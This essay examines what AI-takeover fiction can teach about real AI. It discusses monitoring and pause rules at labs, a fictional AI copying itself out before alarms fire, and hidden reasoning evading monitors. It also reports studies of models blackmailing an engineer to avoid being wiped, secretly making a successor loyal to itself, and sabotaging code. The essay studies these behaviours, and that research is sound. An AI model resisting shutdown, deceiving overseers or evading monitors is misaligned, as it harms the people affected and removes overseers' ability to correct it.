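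Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book object that it relies on parables where it needs evidence, and that methods of supervising AI have often worked. A writer can also defeat any precaution by making the AI cleverer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, reasonably, that people can't list all the options of a mind better than theirs. But their reply applies to an AI that is already superintelligent, and the critics are mostly talking about the models that come before it. If those models try to escape while they are still bad at it, people will have evidence and time to act.

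In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares outline a version with no sudden leap. AI slowly spreads through the economy, people patch each problem as it appears, and on an ordinary Tuesday the machines reach the point where they can take over if they work together. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred stories with the same ending would be more convincing than one. But more stories would help only if they didn't all share a premise, and these all assume that people keep building more capable AIs without learning how to give them the right goals. They also say that their case rests on the arguments earlier in the book, not on the details of the story.

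### When real alarms went off

Real companies have had early failures too. In August 2026, after a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning (training by reward) run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models got into real organisations' systems during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

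Under OpenAI's new rule for alarms, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring software must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting anything worrying. Staff must then pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For Branwen's managers, by contrast, LevAIthan's warning has no effect until somebody confirms it.

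OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October 2026, this time halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models, because a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, much as Turry's did before the fatal hour online. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

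Clippy's first night is a rough test of whether that is fast enough. Copying 50 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 11 hours. If OpenAI's staff needed the full hour to respond, less than a tenth of the file would get out, and in 35 seconds less than a thousandth would. With a connection ten times as fast, nine-tenths would get out within the hour, so the time people spend deciding matters far more than the 35 seconds. But these limits apply only after something sets off an alarm, and Clippy didn't set one off.

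Detection is therefore the weaker part of the system. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that a model's written reasoning doesn't always show its real motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI says it designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. Sable's private language is an extreme version of this problem.

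The monitoring also adds about 20 per cent to the computing that OpenAI needs, which is a real disadvantage in a race. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held. The Next Web notes that neither company is stopping and that both are moving towards stock market listings. Robotica's engineers connected Turry because they feared competitors, which is a realistic motive. If ten companies decide independently, and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding back from a dangerous step, the chance that all ten hold back is about 35 per cent.

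An agreement could make their decisions depend on one another. OpenAI has called for countries to take compatible approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, but governments have agreed on very little of this so far. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. It sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI the same month, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

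OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that companies sometimes notice a problem and stop for it. They are much weaker evidence about an AI like Turry, because an incident becomes public only if somebody detects it. Deliberate tests are more informative, since the company knows how many attempts there were. If its models tried to get out 300 times and the monitors caught every attempt, the company could be about 95 per cent confident that the monitors would miss fewer than one in a hundred attempts of that kind. But a much more capable AI might try something the testers hadn't thought of, and the company couldn't work out how often that would succeed, even from a perfect score.

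## What can such a story show about real AI?

A company can test its AI monitors only against escapes that somebody has thought of. Stories can be a source of more, but their writers also have to keep readers interested, and even a carefully researched plot can be very unlikely. How much readers can learn about real AI from a plot depends partly on what its writer was trying to do.

### What the writers claim

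Gwern Branwen claims little for *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, which he introduces as a story that may "help stretch your imagination" about the machine learning of 2022. A story can do that even if its events are unlikely, as long as they are possible.

Williams doesn't think the AI's development in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* is very realistic, but he needed it for the story, above all to get to the last chapter. In the novel, a clever programmer writes and debugs the AI like any other software, which is how most people in the 1970s and early 1980s expected AI to arrive. Williams compared its hardware to a brain, assuming that each processor could do the work of about a thousand nerve cells. By 1994 he knew that faster chips might make such a huge machine unnecessary. Looking back, he expected that a real AI would need something like a childhood and that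 people would discover techniques that work instead of designing a mind, a forecast that has held up much better than the one in the novel.

Iceman came to a similar view of *Friendship is Optimal*. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, posted on the story's eleventh anniversary in 2023, he called the story a product of its time that had not predicted how AI turned out. He recalled that people around 2012 expected an AI to reason with symbols and maximize a utility function, a formula that scores how good each outcome is. Somebody would write a first version that kept improving its own source code, and a mistake in the formula would turn it against us. His plot relies on this picture, since Celest-A.I. follows a programmed definition of "human". Today's language models learn from examples and have no such definition in their code. They can still misjudge who counts as human, but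 nobody can find the mistake by reading the program.

Iceman also argued, in a comment in *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*, that systems trained in this way don't seem likely to suddenly take off or turn on their makers. Somebody replied that a takeoff couldn't start until AI could develop its own software without close help from a skilled programmer, which it could not yet do. The reply was fair, since even in October 2026 OpenAI's agents failed at most of the longer research tasks that people gave them. The lack of a takeoff so far is therefore weak evidence either way.

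Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest claim, calling their ending a best guess about what physics allows. But they slowed down the middle of the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to make it feel plausible, and they point out that real events don't have to feel plausible. Most people learned that atomic bombs existed when one destroyed Hiroshima. In 2021 experts were saying that AI wouldn't master human language any time soon, and ChatGPT came out the next year. If a writer slows a plot down to make it convincing, its dates reflect what readers find believable as well as how fast AI might develop.

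### Characters who are not evidence

Yudkowsky had warned against learning about AI from stories long before he co-wrote one. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that when he tried to introduce advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, he had coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk.

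Yudkowsky's main objection is that stories don't contain probabilities. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30 per cent chance and another 45, or admit to having no idea, but a novelist has to pick one and describe it. He parodied a story told in probabilities, with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an ordinary crowbar with 20. Writers also pick outcomes that are fun to watch. He quoted Nick Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, although this may be much more probable than a human victory over robot soldiers.

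Yudkowsky complains that people treat films as historical cases, as though Skynet's war had happened on another planet, even though hardly anybody thinks a film shows the actual future. He once did this himself, when somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel to show that linking brains to computers wouldn't increase intelligence much. Yudkowsky indignantly objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character was fictional.

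A plot can still be evidence of what its author expects, if the author was trying to forecast. So the ending of Yudkowsky and Soares's story counts as the opinion of two people who have thought about the subject for years. Williams's account of how his machine came to exist is almost worthless as evidence, because he doesn't believe it himself.

Yudkowsky also thought that starting from a film skips most of the evidence needed to single out its scenario. He treated the human-filled capsules of *The Matrix* as a 100-bit claim. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim, and a 100-bit claim starts at odds of about one in 2¹⁰⁰, or one in 10³⁰. After 98 bits of evidence, the odds are one to four, and after ten more they are 256 to one in favour. The number 100 is only an illustration, but almost all the evidence is needed to pick one scenario out of the countless alternatives. People who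 ask whether the future will be like *The Matrix* act as if someone had already collected the first 98 bits.

### A chain of five steps

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely while making it less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in "Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning" (1983), partly with professional forecasters. In 1982 they asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high. But the two events together can't be more probable than the break alone, because the break happens whenever both do. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

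A takeover story supplies reasons in the same way. Tim Urban's tale of Turry, the handwriting machine, has roughly five steps:

1. Turry becomes far more capable than its makers realise.
2. They connect it to the internet.
3. It uses the hour online to get beyond their control.
4. It prepares a worldwide attack for a month without anybody noticing.
5. The attack kills everyone.

If a reader gives each of the story's five steps an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 33 per cent chance of coming true. The reader can therefore find every scene convincing and still think the whole plot is unlikely. With a 50 per cent chance at each step, the total is only 3 per cent.

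This calculation is easy to abuse. An AI that has fooled its makers and escaped their control is probably very capable, so the last two steps should get higher probabilities than they would on their own. Setting both at 95 per cent raises the overall probability to 46 per cent. A sceptic can also make almost any event look impossible by dividing it into enough steps.

The 33 per cent is also the chance of Turry's story only, not of an AI takeover by any route. Ten independent routes to takeover, each with a 10 per cent chance, would give a 65 per cent chance that at least one happens. Real routes aren't independent, since most need somebody to build a very capable AI with the wrong goal, and that lowers the figure. Even so, showing that Turry's month of secrecy is absurd rules out only one route.

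### A route and its gaps

The best defence of these stories is that some questions don't call for a probability. One workable route to harm is enough to refute the claim that a program can't do any harm in the world because it has no hands. Branwen's Clippy pays for computers with stolen cryptocurrency, and when a cloud company wants to speak to the customer, it makes a video call with a synthetic face. Each of those steps is possible, so the claim fails even if the rest of the story is unlikely.

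Writing out how an AI takes over also exposes the missing steps. In an argument, people can go straight from "superintelligent" to "in control of the Earth", but a novelist has to decide what happens in between. The stories still leave gaps, such as Turry's month of unnoticed preparation and the training of Clippy's huge successor. Williams's gap is the most informative because he filled it with invented physics, which is the part to question when asking whether a real machine could rewrite the universe.

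People who work in computer security have a norm that anyone who reports a flaw should supply a working attack, known as a proof of concept, or go away. Iceman thinks people who worry about AI should follow it too and not believe in a danger until they have an example. Others answered that a system isn't safe just because nobody has demonstrated an attack. One pointed out that cryptographers were already holding a conference about attacks by quantum computers in 2006, when the most a quantum computer had done was factor 15 into 3 × 5.

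The cryptographers had a mathematical proof that a larger machine would break their codes, but stories come with no such proof. A story is more like a bug report, in which somebody describes what might go wrong and an engineer still has to test whether it does.

### What fiction does to its readers

People pick up beliefs from fiction. In "Learning Facts from Fiction", Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger (2003) gave people short stories containing false statements about the real world, then a general-knowledge test. The readers gave some of the false statements as answers, and often thought they had known them before reading the stories.

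There is some evidence about AI in particular. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018), in "Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?", surveyed Americans about weapons that choose their own targets. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. That doesn't prove the films changed their minds, since people who already distrust machines may enjoy such films more. The survey was also about weapons, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone has come to expect an AI to fill the universe with paperclips.

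Some critics of the debate on AI risk go further and claim that many of its assumptions come from fan fiction. They usually name *Friendship is Optimal* and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's very long novel about a Harry with a scientific education. They think people who came to the debate through such stories treat a good plot as a forecast. Participants in the debate have called this plainly false, and one had deliberately avoided reading the Harry Potter novel.

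The dates count against the strong claim that fan fiction gave people their picture of runaway AI. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, Bostrom published the paperclip example in 2003, and Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about takeoff in 2008. Yudkowsky started his novel in 2010, and Iceman's story followed in 2012. The novel also isn't about a runaway AI, so while it could easily have brought people into the debate, they would have had to get their picture of one from somewhere else. Fan fiction may well have affected who joined the discussion and how they liked to argue.

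### Asking a model what Skynet should do

Researchers have also used fiction to test AI models. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall 824 works, mostly science fiction, and list the moments when a robot or an AI makes an important decision. The model turned these into 9,056 questions, each with several possible actions. It misremembered *The Terminator*, describing Skynet as wanting to protect life on the planet, when in the film Skynet wants to protect itself.

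The main test used 51 questions from six works, including *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Three people judged whether each of 264 actions was desirable, and all three agreed on 189 of them. Sermanet and colleagues then asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the same actions.

| Whose choices or judgements | Agreement with the human raters |
|---|---|
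| The machines in the original works | 21.2% |
| Random guessing | 52.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with no rules | 79.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with an amended version of the Three Laws | 95.8% |

Without rules, the bare model judged about 150 of the 189 agreed actions correctly, while the best score was about 181. The comparison isn't quite fair to the bare model, because it had to decide whether an action was desirable, while the others only had to check whether it broke a rule. When the researchers told the bare model to swap its ideas of good and bad, its agreement with people fell to 23.3 per cent, close to the fictional machines' score.

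Sermanet and colleagues gave Gemini a set of rules and asked it about a paperclip machine that could turn all atoms, including people, into paperclips. Gemini rejected that plan and approved of the machine asking its creators for guidance. Sermanet and colleagues concluded that the paperclip story is unlikely, because an AI clever enough to take over the economy would also have the common sense to see that nobody wanted everything turned into paperclips. They also had a model sort the reasons for bad decisions across 783 works, and the most common was misunderstood instructions, at 14.8 per cent.

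That is a good objection to stories where the machine misunderstands an order, such as Lem's. It doesn't affect Bostrom's argument, because his machine can understand what people want and still not care. Branwen's program, for example, knows that its makers never intended it to seize control of its own reward, but it wants the reward anyway. Testing whether a model can recognize a bad action therefore can't show whether it would take that action.

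### Do stories about hostile AI make AI hostile?

Language model developers have a more practical reason to care about these stories, because the models are trained on them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes a common explanation of why this might matter, called the persona selection model. In this account, a language model first learns to imitate all sorts of characters from its training text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If most of the AIs in the text lie and seize power, the model may predict that an AI assistant will do the same.

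Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), far fewer than a leading model has. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, including villains such as HAL 9000, using a list of forbidden terms that flagged about 9 per cent of the text. For the other two, they added millions of invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, about 1 per cent of the total. The AIs behave badly in one set of documents and well in the other. The documents included research papers, news articles and passages of science fiction.

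The researchers then gave the models thousands of situations with two possible actions. One situation, based on the scenario *AI 2027*, asks whether an AI designing its successor should secretly make it loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The added documents covered the situations in the middle column but not those in the last column.

| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
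|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affects how a model expects an AI to act, but the evidence against hostile stories in particular is weaker. Adding documents about bad behaviour made only a small difference, and none in situations the documents didn't cover. Removing text had a larger effect, but the filter removed news, research and fiction together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing the fiction.

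Tice and colleagues trained all four models further to act as chat assistants. After this, the one that had read about badly behaved AIs did better than the one that had read ordinary text, perhaps because a model that knows bad behaviour well is easier to train out of it. But hostile documents had a lasting effect in some versions where the researchers added them only late in training. The benefit of the good examples also lasted. When the instructions called for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model that had read the good examples chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one that had read ordinary text.

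Anthropic has blamed science fiction for blackmail attempts by its own models. In one test, Claude handles a company's email, learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe Claude, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Some versions of Claude threatened to expose him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that Claude's safety training was too heavily made up of ordinary chat and left it unprepared to act on its own, so it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the test had a different name.

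The researchers wrote that Claude "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. Leistner (2026) reported the claim under a more definite headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. Kutasov and colleagues added stories about admirable AIs, along with documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. This shows that the added material reduced blackmail, but not that hostile stories caused it, because the researchers didn't test the effect of removing those stories.

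A fix that used no fiction worked at least as well. The researchers trained Claude on chats in which it advises people facing their own ethical dilemmas. On a set of three tests, bad behaviour fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. This supports the idea that Claude's safety training had a gap, regardless of what had filled it.

According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. That score is less impressive for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained both on very similar situations. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since described four other failures in leading models, including sabotaged code and help with fraud.

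A story can change how an AI behaves even if no AI appears in it. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people who give advice. In 100 of the stories, somebody insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. When tested in ordinary chats on other subjects, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of the chats in which the user insulted it, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in less than 1 per cent of the chats with insults.

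The model also copied some characters more than others. In another set of stories, helpful characters start talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talk about crows. The model picked up the helpful characters' habit. If the same holds for fictional machines, Skynet may be fairly harmless for a chatbot to read about, because it is nothing like a chatbot. Turry, whose engineers enjoy chatting with it, could be a worse influence. This is a guess, since the stories in the experiment had only human characters.

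Branwen built his plot on this effect four years before these experiments. His program, HQU, reads the web page about Clippy only because the censors who cleaned its training text didn't think to ban the word "paperclip". It notices that its history looks just like Clippy's and estimates a 0.001 per cent chance that it is Clippy. This nudges it towards doing what Clippy would do, such as learning to hack. It then takes its own behaviour as further evidence, and the chance rises to 0.1 per cent. At the rate Branwen gives, reaching even odds would take about another seven hours, but HQU gets there at once by breaking into another computer, which only Clippy would do.

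The experiments support the idea that a model can learn how to behave from text about AIs, and Claude's blackmail looks a lot like HQU's role-play. The Next Web observes that the harm is the same whether or not the AI is only playing a part. But Tice and colleagues needed millions of documents to change how their models behaved, whereas HQU changes after reading one web page. HQU's motive also comes from its training, which has already taught it to pursue reward, and the story about Clippy only gives it a plan. A better list of banned words would have kept that page away from HQU, but it might have thought of the plan anyway.
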